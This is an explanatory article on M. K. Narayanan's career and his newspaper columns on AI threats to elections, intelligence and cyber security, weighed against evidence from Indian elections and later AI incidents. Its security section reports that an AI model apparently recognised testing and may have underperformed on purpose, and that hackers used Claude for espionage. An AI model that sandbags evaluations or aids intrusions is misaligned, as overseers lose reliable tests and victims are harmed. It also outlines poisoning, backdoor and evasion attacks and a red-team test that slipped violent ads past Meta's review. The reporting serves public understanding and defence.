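# M. K. Narayanan's warnings on AI threats to security and democracy

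## Narayanan's career and his columns on AI

M. K. Narayanan (Mayankote Kelath Narayanan, born 10 March 1934) is a retired Indian police officer who ran the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, and later served as National Security Adviser and as Governor of West Bengal. In retirement he writes opinion columns for The Hindu, an English-language daily based in Chennai. Two of them, from October 2023 and March 2024, are about artificial intelligence, which he regards as a danger to elections, to intelligence and defence, and to the balance of power between states. He is not Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who also writes about AI.

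### The Intelligence Bureau

Narayanan joined the Indian Police Service, the national corps that supplies senior officers to the states and central agencies, in 1955. After a short posting in what was then Madras State, he moved in February 1959 to the Intelligence Bureau, where he spent most of the next three decades. His early work there was on communism. Phadnis writes in *Newsmaker*, a January 2010 profile for the Business Standard newspaper, that he first proved himself in the removal of Kerala's elected communist government, which New Delhi dismissed in 1959. A colleague who joined the Bureau in July 1967 recalls in Outlook India's *Why A New NSA Now?* that Narayanan was by then an assistant director in the division dealing with communism and was already known as a brilliant analyst.

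In 1968 the government moved foreign intelligence from the Bureau to a new agency, the Research and Analysis Wing. The move was one result of India's defeat by China in 1962, which many people blamed partly on poor intelligence. Narayanan bitterly opposed the split, and Phadnis reports that he still thought it wrong in 2010. He wanted information to go to one place, and when he later worked in the Prime Minister's Office he made sure that every Indian intelligence agency sent him its reports.

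He directed the Bureau twice, and accounts disagree about when. The best dates, 1987 to 1990 and 1991 to 1992, come from the World Policy Conference's *Mayankote Narayanan* (2024), an official speaker's biography. In 1990, between the two terms, he headed the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses what the various agencies collect. NatStrat's *M K Narayanan*, a short profile from an Indian think tank, also starts the first term in 1987. Phadnis starts it in 1988, but this is probably a slip, because the same passage also dates India's airdrop of supplies over Jaffna to 1988, and the airdrop took place in June 1987. Domain-b's *M K Narayanan to handle NSA duties* (2005), a news report from the day after he took over the adviser's duties, gives 1989.

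Both terms involved Sri Lanka, where Tamil separatists were fighting the government. The Bureau had trained some of the fighters, who then turned on India. During the first term Narayanan met Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers, whom the Indian authorities were more or less confining to a Delhi hotel. In May 1991, during the second term, a Tamil Tiger suicide bomber killed the former prime minister Rajiv Gandhi. Phadnis calls the assassination India's biggest intelligence failure. Narayanan retired the following year.

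### National Security Adviser and Governor

He came back in May 2004, when the new prime minister, Manmohan Singh, made him special adviser on security and intelligence. He could have had the more senior post of National Security Adviser then, Phadnis writes, but he was living in Chennai and looking after his ailing mother. J. N. Dixit took the post and died in office on 3 January 2005. Singh gave Narayanan the duties the next day "till further orders", domain-b reported. The full appointment followed on 25 January, after India's ambassador in Washington turned the post down.

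The India-US civil nuclear agreement was his main diplomatic work during his five years as adviser. Other countries had refused to sell India reactors and fuel because it had tested nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the agreement, India opened its civilian reactors, but not its weapons programme, to international inspection and gained access to the civilian nuclear trade. The World Policy Conference biography describes Narayanan as the agreement's principal negotiator and architect, and says he led the talks with other powers over four years. NatStrat credits him with "a significant role", which is a safer description because speaker biographies tend to flatter and Phadnis records that he initially differed with Singh over the agreement.

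In November 2008, ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, attacked hotels, a railway station and other targets in Mumbai, killing 166 people. Narayanan offered to resign, but Singh asked him to stay. The attacks and the arrival of P. Chidambaram, a strong home minister, still weakened Narayanan's control over the security establishment. In January 2010 he left to become Governor of West Bengal, a largely ceremonial post he held until mid-2014.

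Two of the worst intelligence failures in India's history happened while Narayanan held senior security posts. So when he writes in October 2023 about the Hamas attack on Israel, and the part AI may have played in Israel's surprise, he knows from experience how an agency can miss an attack, but he relies on others' accounts of Israeli systems.

Narayanan left the adviser's post in January 2010, almost thirteen years before the release of ChatGPT. He gained whatever knowledge he has of current AI outside government, some of it in business.

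### Cyber warfare and CyQureX

Narayanan was warning about digital threats well before generative AI became a public issue. On 16 January 2019 he spoke at a one-day seminar in Kolkata. The organisers' record, the Bengal Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Cyber Terrorism and the Economy* (2019), shows a gathering of retired generals and intelligence chiefs, bankers, and executives from firms such as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services. The wire report of his remarks, Business Standard's *India should strengthen cyber warfare capabilities* (2019), says he argued that India needed to strengthen its ability both to protect its own networks and to break into other people's.

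He reasoned that India was already among the five countries hit hardest by cyber attacks. More of Indian life was moving online, with the national identity card, Aadhaar, in use almost everywhere, and the spread of internet-connected devices would give attackers more ways in. He also reasoned that hiding one's identity online was getting easier, and that once malicious code reaches the open market, hackers anywhere can buy it and adapt it to new targets.

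That last step is correct, but it fits poorly with the call for offensive capability. A state that builds tools for attack creates more code that can leak. In 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools it had taken from the US National Security Agency, and within weeks other attackers had built one of them into WannaCry, ransomware that disabled computers around the world, including in British hospitals. A government might still decide that the capability is worth the risk, but the remarks reported from Kolkata do not cover that trade-off.

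He also called quantum computing a "demonic threat" and urged government and industry to replace old encryption protocols. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. His language was lurid, but his advice was ordinary good practice. The US standards agency published its first final standards for quantum-resistant encryption in August 2024.

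By the middle of 2020 Narayanan was executive chairman of CyQureX, a cyber security company. LittleSis' *CyQureX*, an entry in a public database of business and political connections, lists the company as a joint venture, begun in 2017, between the Hinduja Group, a large Indian-founded conglomerate, and NJK Holding, an American firm. It is based in London, and its main product is the "software-defined perimeter", which hides each service on a network until the system has checked the user and device, then opens a connection to that service alone. On a conventional network, anyone who gets past the guarded edge can move around inside fairly freely.

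In Kolkata, Narayanan told his audience that "growing interconnectivity has effectively demolished traditional security perimeters". This is a fair summary of what many security engineers think, and it is also roughly the argument used to sell the product.

On 29 July 2020 the news agency ANI carried the announcement of a partnership between CyQureX and the Indian technology company Tech Mahindra. In the announcement, Narayanan said he hoped the alliance would use AI, blockchain and other new technologies to protect businesses, critical infrastructure and government. Three years later he was warning that a state can depend on AI too much. The two positions are compatible, since people can trust a useful tool too much, but a reader of the columns alone would not guess that he had once promoted AI as a means of defence.

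Chairing CyQureX, a cyber security company, gave Narayanan a commercial reason to stress cyber threats. However, the author's note under his October 2023 column, as a policy institute later reprinted it, lists the post as a former one, so he does not appear to have had that interest when he wrote his columns on AI.

### Generative AI, deepfakes and AGI

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. A developer trains a model on a very large collection of existing material. The model picks up statistical patterns in that material, such as which words tend to follow which or how light falls on a face, and uses them to produce something new that fits the request. Most earlier commercial AI sorted things instead, for example by flagging a card payment as likely fraud or matching a face to a passport photograph. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made generative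 AI familiar to the public. Narayanan's first column on the subject appeared eleven months later.

A deepfake is realistic fake audio, images or video made with AI. Typically, someone feeds recordings of a real person into a model, which learns the face or voice well enough to show that person saying or doing things they never said or did. Narayanan describes deepfakes in the October 2023 column without using the word, when he writes of false voices that sound "eerily familiar".

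Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to define. The term usually means AI that equals or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, and researchers have no agreed test for it. In *The Explosion of Digital Uncertainty*, the Michael Dukakis Institute's reprint of that column, Narayanan defines AGI as AI "equal and or superior to human intelligence" and says it will replace human judgment, intuition and creativity. A few paragraphs later, he also describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans in many areas, including economically valuable work. This closely follows the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter, but OpenAI wrote "most economically valuable work", which is a much stricter requirement than "many areas".

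He is also inconsistent about whether AGI exists. In most of the column he describes it as a future development, whose dawn is "impending" and which will arrive "sooner rather than later". But he also writes that "today, AGI seems to imitate forms of reasoning", which makes sense only as a remark about the chatbots of 2023. He lists a flood of fake content and cloned voices among the dangers of AGI, though generative AI can produce both without it.

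This looseness makes the column sound more speculative than it is. Several of the dangers he attributes to AGI require only tools that were already on sale when he wrote, so readers can check them against events without waiting for AGI or defining it. Other claims, such as the replacement of human judgment across whole sectors, depend on much more capable systems.

### The two columns

In order of publication, the columns are:

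- "The Explosion of Digital Uncertainty", 19 October 2023. Narayanan argues that societies have come to depend on digital systems that few people understand, and that AI, and before long AGI, will turn this dependence into a means of manipulation, disruption and foreign control.
- "Many elections, AI's dark dimension", 18 March 2024. He argues that AI, and deepfakes in particular, could mislead voters in a year when many countries, India among them, were going to the polls.

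The October column's title comes from the reprint by the Michael Dukakis Institute, a policy institute in Boston. The date comes from *Exponential Explosion of Digital Uncertainty* (rufusonline, 2023), a reader's blog post that discussed the column the day The Hindu published it.

These are newspaper opinion pieces. In a little over a thousand words, the October column covers the layers of hardware and software under the digital economy, psychological manipulation, corporate assets, AGI, inequality, colonialism and the war in Gaza, with no more than a few paragraphs on each. Narayanan gives no references. He also tells no stories from his own service, which is a pity, because he knows things about it that his readers don't.

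Narayanan's treatment of corporate assets is a good example of how he argues. He writes that almost a third of companies in the more advanced countries now invest more in intangible assets than in physical ones, and that by "another estimate" intangibles make up over half of the market value of the top 500 companies. He names no source for either figure. He concludes that these companies are putting themselves directly at risk from AI. Even if both figures are right, he would need to say which assets he means and what an attacker does to them. Intangible assets include patents, brands, software, customer data and the skills of staff, and AI threatens these in very different ways, or hardly at all. A thief with AI tools might steal a customer database, but would gain nothing by stealing a patent, since patents are already public.

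He relies on unnamed authorities elsewhere as well. He bases his account of Israel's intelligence failure on "some experts", whom he cites twice. At first he hedges it properly, writing that AI was "possibly" a factor and that Hamas "appears" to have fed misleading information into Israeli systems, but he states the lesson he draws at the end without any hedge. The column came out twelve days after the attack of 7 October, too soon for any inquiry to have established what had gone wrong, so the experts were presumably guessing too.

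Most of his other claims are forecasts without dates or probabilities. Phrases like "almost certain" and "sooner rather than later" convey how worried he is, but they give readers little to check. Readers can check the mechanisms behind the forecasts, such as whether fake audio changes votes or whether an adversary can mislead an AI system by controlling its inputs.

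## How AI could mislead voters and erode public trust

Narayanan's column on elections came out a month before India began voting in its 2024 general election. His argument has five steps:

1. Generative AI makes falsehoods cheap, so people can produce them in bulk.
2. Deepfakes make some of these falsehoods realistic enough to pass for recordings of real events.
3. Micro-targeting, the practice of sending each small group of voters the message most likely to move it, carries the falsehoods to receptive people.
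4. The volume confuses voters, who can no longer sort true from false. He forecast that disinformation would "overwhelm the electorate".
5. Voters who cannot tell what is real stop trusting information in general, including accurate information.

Few people dispute that AI can produce convincing fakes cheaply. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a research overview, reports that AI-made audio, video, faces and tweets may sometimes be indistinguishable from the real thing. The weaker claim is that such fakes will confuse the electorate, since even a perfect fake may go unseen or be believed only by people who already detest its target. The Economist's *How worried should you be about AI disrupting elections?* likewise argues that disinformation will become easier to make but matters less than people think. Its example is the Spanish flu, when opponents of masks sent fake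 telegrams in the surgeon-general's name.

Narayanan also writes of AI "determinism". Technological determinism is the old idea that a technology, once it exists, largely fixes how a society develops. He seems to mean something similar, that AI will increasingly shape what voters believe, and so how they vote, whatever anyone intends. This view leaves out the parties that choose whether to commission fakes and the platforms that choose whether to carry them.

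Narayanan did not expect the worst in 2024 because he thought campaigns had had too little time to adapt general-purpose AI to their own candidates and voters. He concluded that "panic is not warranted", although the next round of elections might be worse. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast of an overwhelmed electorate, unless that forecast was mainly about later elections.

### Cognitive warfare and truth decay

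In his October 2023 column, Narayanan widens the argument to attacks on government itself through cognitive warfare, the use of information and technology to change how a population thinks and behaves, often without its knowledge. In the Michael Dukakis Institute reprint, he ranks it alongside war at sea, in the air and in space. Attackers try to destabilise institutions, above all governments, and powerful non-state actors manipulate the news media. He expects a country to lose public trust, confidential information and "governance capabilities" as a result, and he thinks a change in the population's behaviour would be even more dangerous.

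He calls part of this process "truth decay", a phrase the American think tank RAND popularised in 2018. It means the loss of shared trust in facts and in the institutions that supply them. He writes that governments already spend heavily on countering false information and that this may not be enough.

Narayanan does not explain how losing public trust makes a government unable to govern, but the link is easy to see. Governments depend on voluntary cooperation, such as people leaving home before a cyclone or accepting that their party has lost. If enough people take official messages for fakes, officials have to use force or give up. It is harder to tell how much of the distrust comes from AI, since governments can also lose trust by lying or failing.

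They can also spread falsehoods themselves. The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, an article from the run-up to the 2024 vote, describes misinformation as a regular part of Indian party strategy. It also cites a Washington Post investigation of the Disinfo Lab, which an Indian intelligence officer set up, allegedly to discredit foreign critics of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. As a former intelligence chief, Narayanan might have had useful views on this.

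There is some evidence for his last step, general mistrust. When the public knows that fakes exist, dishonest people can dismiss real recordings as fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend." *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* adds that teaching people about deepfakes may make this worse.

In India in 2023, K. Annamalai, a politician in Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), released two audio clips in which P. Thiagarajan, a minister in the Tamil Nadu state government, appeared to accuse his own party of corruption. Thiagarajan said the clips were AI fabrications. The news site Rest of World asked three independent experts to examine them. According to the Reuters Institute, they found that someone may have tampered with the first clip, but that the second was authentic. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS, whose team did some of the analysis, says fact-checkers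 see many such denials, but there is not yet enough evidence that they lower public confidence in information generally.

### The Pew survey

Narayanan backs up his fears for Indian democracy with a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, on support for authoritarian rule. Pew's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) reports that 85% of Indians favour at least one of two authoritarian systems, the highest share among 24 countries. The lowest was 8%, in Sweden.

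However, Pew did not ask people to choose between democracy and dictatorship. It described five systems and asked of each one separately whether it would be a good or bad way to govern the country. The full results, from Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal*, look like this for India:

| System, as Pew described it | Indians calling it good, 2023 |
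|---|---|
| Experts, not elected officials, make decisions | 82% |
| Citizens vote directly on major national issues | 80% |
| Elected representatives decide what becomes law | 79% |
| The military rules the country | 72% |
| A strong leader decides without interference from parliament or the courts | 67% |

Indians approved of every system on the list. Since 79% approved of representative democracy and 85% of at least one authoritarian system, at least 64% must have approved of both. Pew also asked people to say in their own words what would improve their democracy. Greece, Israel and Spain were the only countries where even 1% proposed replacing it with something undemocratic.

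Hilal Ahmed, a political scientist in New Delhi, argues in ThePrint's *3 survey results that tell us what Indians think about democracy* that Indian voters have long wanted decisive leaders, and that this does not necessarily mean they disregard democracy. He reads the military figure as a sign of how much Indians trust the army. His interpretation is plausible up to a point, but Pew's wording about parliament and the courts was quite explicit, and two trends support Narayanan's worry. Approval of a strong leader rose from 55% in 2017 to 67% in 2023, and the share of Indians who called representative democracy "very good" fell from 44% to 36%.

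AI can explain little of this, because Pew finished its interviews in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. At most, the survey suggests that a campaign against parliament or the courts would find a receptive audience in India.

### The Gemini controversy

In February 2024 Google's chatbot, Gemini, caused two rows, one of them over the pictures it generated. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation that engineers had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

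The other row, in India, began when a user of the social network X asked Gemini whether Modi was a fascist and posted its answer that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Gemini did not answer as clearly about other leaders. The Reuters Institute names them as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, while the South China Morning Post names Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, said the answer about Modi broke Indian law. Google replied that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and political topics.

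This is weak evidence that AI misleads voters. The answer reported an accusation that critics do make, and presented it as one. Any bias was in the comparison with other leaders. The pictures were false because of a blunder, and nobody had aimed them at voters. Still, the episode points to a danger unrelated to deepfakes. Voters who ask a chatbot political questions may assume its answers are neutral, even though they depend partly on tuning decisions that a company made in private.

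The government's response carried its own risks. In March the ministry issued an advisory telling companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested AI models to Indian users. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), it also required embedded data to make AI content traceable, and warned platforms against any bias or threat to "the integrity of the electoral process". The ministry dropped the permission requirement within weeks, after an outcry from start-ups. Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer. The Reuters Institute article concludes that damaging laws could be a bigger risk to India than the technology. A minister's claim that an unflattering AI answer was illegal makes that conclusion more plausible.

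### India's 2024 general election

Indians cast more than 640 million votes between April and June 2024, and the parties used AI heavily. *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, says they spent an estimated US$50 million on authorised AI content, or about eight cents per vote. The essay gives no source for the estimate, so it is a rough guide at best.

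Campaigns spent much of the money on things they have always done. The BJP used AI to translate Modi's Hindi speeches into eight other Indian languages. In Tamil Nadu, one party used AI to have its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018, address a conference by video. The Congress party put Modi's face and voice into a music video about a thief. BJP workers sent voters personalised videos about the government benefits they had received, and some voters took calls from AI imitations of their local representatives' voices.

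The essay counts nearly all of this as constructive because the parties had approved it. That seems too generous to the phone calls. The politician agreed to be imitated, but a voter who thinks a representative has called to discuss local problems is mistaken about something important. These calls and videos are also examples of the micro-targeting Narayanan described, although the candidates' own parties were behind them.

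*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of why the expected wave of deepfakes did not arrive. It draws on interviews with 72 people about AI and political communication, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India. The Indian interviews took place in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai in June 2024, and included people who make online content, such as influencers and political consultants, and people who police it, such as fact-checkers. Fact-checkers and journalists had expected deceptive deepfakes to be the main problem, but saw relatively few. The technology reporter Nilesh Christopher told the researchers that deepfakes had ended up with two uses, voter outreach and political memes.

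Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, and they often made their use of AI obvious because a hidden fake could get them into legal trouble or ruin their reputations. This counts against determinism, since everyone had access to the same tools but fear of consequences changed how people used them. This account may be somewhat too favorable to the creators, because someone who had run a covert smear campaign would have had little reason to tell a researcher about it.

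Daepp and colleagues think the main danger of AI is that it makes propaganda more efficient. Propagandists can use it to reword one message hundreds of times, so that a coordinated campaign looks like many separate people and gets past spam filters. They can also use it to work in languages they do not speak. Repetition makes people more likely to believe a claim, however implausible, so such a campaign could work without deepfakes and be much harder for fact-checkers to notice.

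Fact-checkers' records are consistent with this. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a project of an Indian fact-checking alliance, opened a WhatsApp line in March 2024 where anyone could send suspicious audio or video. Staff ran the files through several detection tools, and if at least three indicated AI, they passed the file to outside specialists. In *Year of elections*, the unit's head, Raina (2024), reports that it reviewed hundreds of different files in its first months. Videos with a synthetic soundtrack outnumbered full deepfakes, and there were many "cheapfakes", made with basic editing software and sometimes an AI voice. Hundreds is a small number for an electorate of almost a billion, but the line was new, and the unit could count only what people found suspicious enough to send in, so it would have missed the most convincing fakes.

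Some of the most damaging material may not have required AI. Police made arrests over a doctored video in which Home Minister Amit Shah seemed to threaten affirmative action for oppressed castes. The news site Context describes another misleading clip, with 43,000 views, in which Congress leader Mallikarjun Kharge appears to promise Hindus' wealth to Muslims. It also quotes researcher Kiran Garimella, who says that 40% of the viral content people forward on WhatsApp has already been fact-checked many times.

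Ekō's *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* (2024) describes a test of Meta, which owns Facebook, during the election. The campaign group wrote 22 inflammatory AI-illustrated advertisements with a partner organisation and submitted them between 8 and 13 May. Meta approved 14, which included calls to kill Muslims and to execute an opposition leader. The group withdrew all the advertisements before publication, so no voter saw them.

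Ekō's fuller briefing, *As India election underway, Meta approves series of violent, inflammatory, Islamophobic AI-generated* (2024), describes the method. The researchers used new dummy accounts outside India and scheduled the advertisements for the 48-hour "silence period" before polling, when Indian rules forbid campaigning. Meta rejected five for hate speech or incitement and three because they might count as political advertising, which needs an authorised account. After the researchers changed a few words or swapped the picture, Meta approved some of the rejected material within 12 hours. In Storyboard18's *Meta approved political ads inciting violence in India*, Meta said that it also checks advertisements after they go live, and that it could not comment on these because the researchers had deleted them.

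The test shows that Meta's first check was poor, but it does not measure how many such advertisements real campaigns got past it. It also undermines Narayanan's reason for staying calm in 2024. The researchers made every picture with ordinary public tools (Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Dall-E) and did not need to tune a model, so if campaigns held back that year, lack of time was probably not the main reason.

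On this evidence, AI-made disinformation did not overwhelm Indian voters in 2024. However, nobody measured its effect on votes, and much of the campaign took place in private WhatsApp groups. The election result doesn't show that effect either. The BJP unexpectedly lost its majority, which the essay on Schneier's blog treats as a hopeful sign for AI in democracy, but a party can lose seats for many reasons.

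### The next round

India has since tightened its rules. In May 2024, during the voting, the Election Commission told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. In October 2025, it told them to add labels covering at least a tenth of the visible area to AI-made campaign images and videos. Labels suit the open, authorised uses that dominated in 2024, but they will be less effective against anonymous forgers, who have no reason to comply.

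Tamil Nadu, Kerala, Assam, West Bengal and Puducherry held elections in spring 2026, the kind of later contest that Narayanan had feared. The Observation Post's *The Ballot in the Machine* (2026), an unsigned newsletter, says the Election Commission acted on more than 11,000 social media posts. The newsletter does not separate AI-made posts from the rest, and the Commission also acts against ordinary hate speech and breaches of campaign rules, so the figure is not a count of deepfakes. A count of AI-made posts alone would still be hard to compare with 2024, because it would rise if the Commission looked harder.

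In Assam, the candidate Kunki Choudhury complained about a fake AI video of her, and police in Kerala opened a case over another deepfake. In Tamil Nadu, a video showed the former chief minister C. N. Annadurai, who died in 1969, asking people to vote for a party that did not exist in his lifetime. The Observation Post treats the video as an attack on the election and says it circulated for hours, long enough to reach millions of voters, but cites no viewing figures. Few people in Tamil Nadu can have thought the endorsement was real, though it could still have won votes through affection for Annadurai, much as a film star's support might. The video of Choudhury is closer to what Narayanan warned about, since voters could easily have believed it was really her.

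Synthetic content was a routine part of these campaigns by 2026, which fits his forecast that the next round would be worse, at least in quantity. Researchers can't tell from the number of posts whether it changed any votes. They would need to know who saw a particular fake and compare those people's votes with the votes of similar people who never saw it.

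## How AI could weaken intelligence, cyber defence and the armed forces

Narayanan worked in security for half a century, and he devoted most of his October 2023 column to it. He added some technical warnings about AI models in his March 2024 column, and returned to cyber attacks and warfare in August 2024 and July 2025.

### Complexity

In the Michael Dukakis Institute reprint, Narayanan begins by describing a digital economy that rests on "layers upon layers" of machine intelligence, software and undependable hardware, joined by protocols that hardly anyone understands. He writes that such complexity "begets vulnerabilities".

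Narayanan doesn't explain how, but most security engineers would agree with him. A banking app uses code that other people wrote, which runs on an operating system, which runs on a chip. Whoever writes each layer makes assumptions about the layers below. Flaws often appear when an unusual combination of events breaks one of those assumptions, and there are too many combinations for anyone to check. Doubling the number of components from ten to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

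*The Making of a Mythos*, a 2026 analysis from MP-IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi, gives the example of a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for unusually tight security. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found the flaw, which had survived 27 years of reviews and audits. A person would have had to follow one very specific chain of reasoning among thousands to find it, and human auditors tend to spend their time on newer code.

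The same analysis describes a similar problem in Indian banking. The banks' core systems are centralised and hard to change, so banks build extra software around them for each new need. Flaws in the combined software take longer to fix, and its oldest parts may contain flaws that nobody has found.

Narayanan thinks companies whose value lies in data are especially exposed. He writes that as they move their records to the cloud and install sensors that constantly send out information, the risks rise "in geometrical progression", which would mean they multiply at every step. He gives no figures, and the cloud is a doubtful example. A large cloud provider usually patches its machines faster than a small firm, although a breach at the provider can expose many customers at once. Sensors are a better example, because their owners often never update them.

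He also calls the machine intelligence in these layers "omniscient", although his column ends with a story about Hamas fooling it.

### The Hamas attack of October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Narayanan, citing unnamed experts, says Israel had relied too heavily on AI and Hamas exploited this. In this account, Hamas hid its intentions by distorting the information that flowed into Israeli AI systems, and Israel's high command did not see the attack coming.

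This is right only if AI systems played a large part in judging whether Hamas would attack, and if Hamas fooled those systems as well as the people who used them. Narayanan offers no evidence for either.

The Israeli military published its inquiries in February 2025 and mostly attributed the failure to human misjudgement. Officers had believed for years that Hamas wanted to go on governing Gaza in relative calm and had no interest in full-scale war. The military had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault across the border, code-named it Jericho Wall, and judged it unrealistic. On the night before the attack, intelligence officers noticed that Hamas operatives had switched on dozens of Israeli SIM cards. Senior commanders discussed the signs by phone and decided that an attack was not imminent.

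The New York Times had already reported part of this in November 2023. It described the Jericho Wall plan and reported that an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel dismissed the scenario as fantasy.

In all these cases the information reached people, who then explained it away. Hamas did use deception. For example, it encouraged Israelis to think it wanted quiet by staying out of the May 2023 fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. But this would have misled an analyst relying on news reports as easily as it misled a computer.

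Narayanan's own comparison also weakens his argument. He notes that some people call the conflict the "Yom Kippur War 2023", after the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel. Israeli intelligence had plenty of warning signs in 1973 as well, and discounted them without any AI involved, because its senior analysts were convinced that Egypt was not ready to fight.

Israel had lined the border with cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns, but on the day of the attack Hamas used small drones to knock many of them out. *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites these "tech-intensive" defences as an example of overdependence on technology. This supports a broad version of Narayanan's lesson, but Hamas disabled the cameras and guns with explosives and did not need to feed them false data.

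Israel's staffing of its intelligence service is better evidence for Narayanan's view. In December 2024, The Washington Post reported complaints from former intelligence personnel that Unit 8200's turn towards AI and engineering had come at the expense of Arabic-speaking analysts and of a culture in which junior staff could easily take a warning to senior commanders. If they are right, enthusiasm for AI did contribute to the failure by influencing whom the unit hired and listened to, a mistake an agency could make even if its AI worked perfectly.

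### Hallucination, poisoning, backdoors and evasion

In the March 2024 column, Narayanan warns of four ways in which AI models go wrong:

- Hallucination: a model produces a false statement that looks as reliable as its true ones. A system that summarises intercepted phone calls might add a meeting that no caller mentioned.
- Poisoning: someone corrupts the data from which a model learns. If enough training photographs of stop signs carry the label "speed limit", the model will learn to misread stop signs.
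- Backdoors: someone plants a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. In 2017, researchers at New York University built a model that read traffic signs normally, but took a stop sign for a speed-limit sign if it had a yellow sticky note on it.
- Evasion: someone shapes an input so that a working model misclassifies it. In 2018, another group got a model to misread a stop sign by putting a few black and white stickers on it. They had not tampered with the model.

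The last three are attacks that people make on AI systems, though Narayanan presents them as capabilities that the systems develop. Only the first, hallucination, needs no attacker. NIST, the US standards agency, classifies the other three as attacks in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which it published in January 2024, two months before the column, and revised in 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It counts most backdoors as a kind of poisoning.

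This mistake would lead a defence ministry to look for the problem in the wrong place. Suppose the ministry is buying software that recognises enemy vehicles in drone footage. Officials who think that models develop poisoning by themselves would watch the model. Knowing that poisoning is an attack would lead them to ask where the training images came from and who could have altered them. They would also look closely at the supplier, because a model with a backdoor passes ordinary tests unless a tester happens to include the trigger.

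None of this stops evasion, which takes only paint or netting on the enemy's own vehicles. To counter it, the ministry could hire people to try to fool the software before it enters service, and give commanders a second source of information, such as radar.

Narayanan had described the roles correctly five months earlier. In his account of 7 October, he explicitly says that Hamas fed misleading information to a working system, which is close to evasion.

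AI systems can also develop troubling behaviour without any attacker. According to MP-IDSA, Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in about 29% of its evaluation transcripts, and it may sometimes have underperformed on purpose. This should worry armed forces that rely on testing to decide whether a system is safe. Checking the training data for poisoning would not solve this problem.

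### AI in cyber attacks since 2023

Narayanan has been warning about cyber attacks since at least 2019. In his column of 13 August 2024, which Drishti IAS's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence* summarises for Indian civil service exam candidates, he called for more vigilance and coordinated global action, and warned that cyber fraud was a growing risk in daily life. Events have mostly supported his warnings about cyber threats. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and had got into a few of them. The model sometimes hindered the attackers by hallucinating passwords that did not work.

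Mythos Preview, five months later, was a larger step. It found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser with no guidance after the first instruction, while an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in a similar study with human guidance. The scan that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost less than US$50 and was one of a thousand runs that cost US$20,000 in total. The model can also write the code that exploits a flaw, which used to take experts long enough that defenders had time to issue a fix first.

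Anthropic gave access to Mythos only to a group of companies and other organisations, most of them American. MP-IDSA doubts that such limits will hold for long. Two security laboratories nearly matched some of its results with cheaper models that anyone could use, and the Chinese firm Qihoo 360 reportedly found around 1,000 vulnerabilities with its own AI tool. But MP-IDSA also notes that Mythos created none of the flaws it found. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws, as Firefox's developers did, so the advantage goes to whoever acts faster.

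In April 2026, CERT-In, the Indian government's cyber security agency, issued a high-severity advisory on AI-driven cyber threats. OECD's *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats*, an AI-written entry in an international database, summarises the advisory. CERT-In warned of automated searches for vulnerabilities, multi-stage attacks and large-scale breaches, and urged organisations and individuals to strengthen their defences. Because the advisory reported no specific incidents, the database lists it as a hazard.

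By the autumn there were reports of real cases. In *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) write that AI malware that copies itself from machine to machine had recently turned up in India and abroad. They want India to build up its ability to evaluate AI systems, monitor them and investigate incidents.

On 23 April 2026, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the information technology minister and the heads of banks and cyber security bodies. She told the banks to secure their systems and called for a way to share intelligence about threats in real time. A panel led by the chairman of the State Bank of India is studying the risks from Mythos.

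Much of India's exposure has little to do with AI. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, but the Indian machines it hit were running outdated software or had not received the fix. MP-IDSA links a 2022 ransomware attack on the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, a leading public hospital in Delhi, to similar neglect. It adds that power grids remain poorly protected despite guidelines from 2021, largely for lack of resources. Slow patching becomes more dangerous as AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. Better tools for finding flaws could make things worse for a while by reporting more serious flaws than short-staffed Indian institutions can fix.

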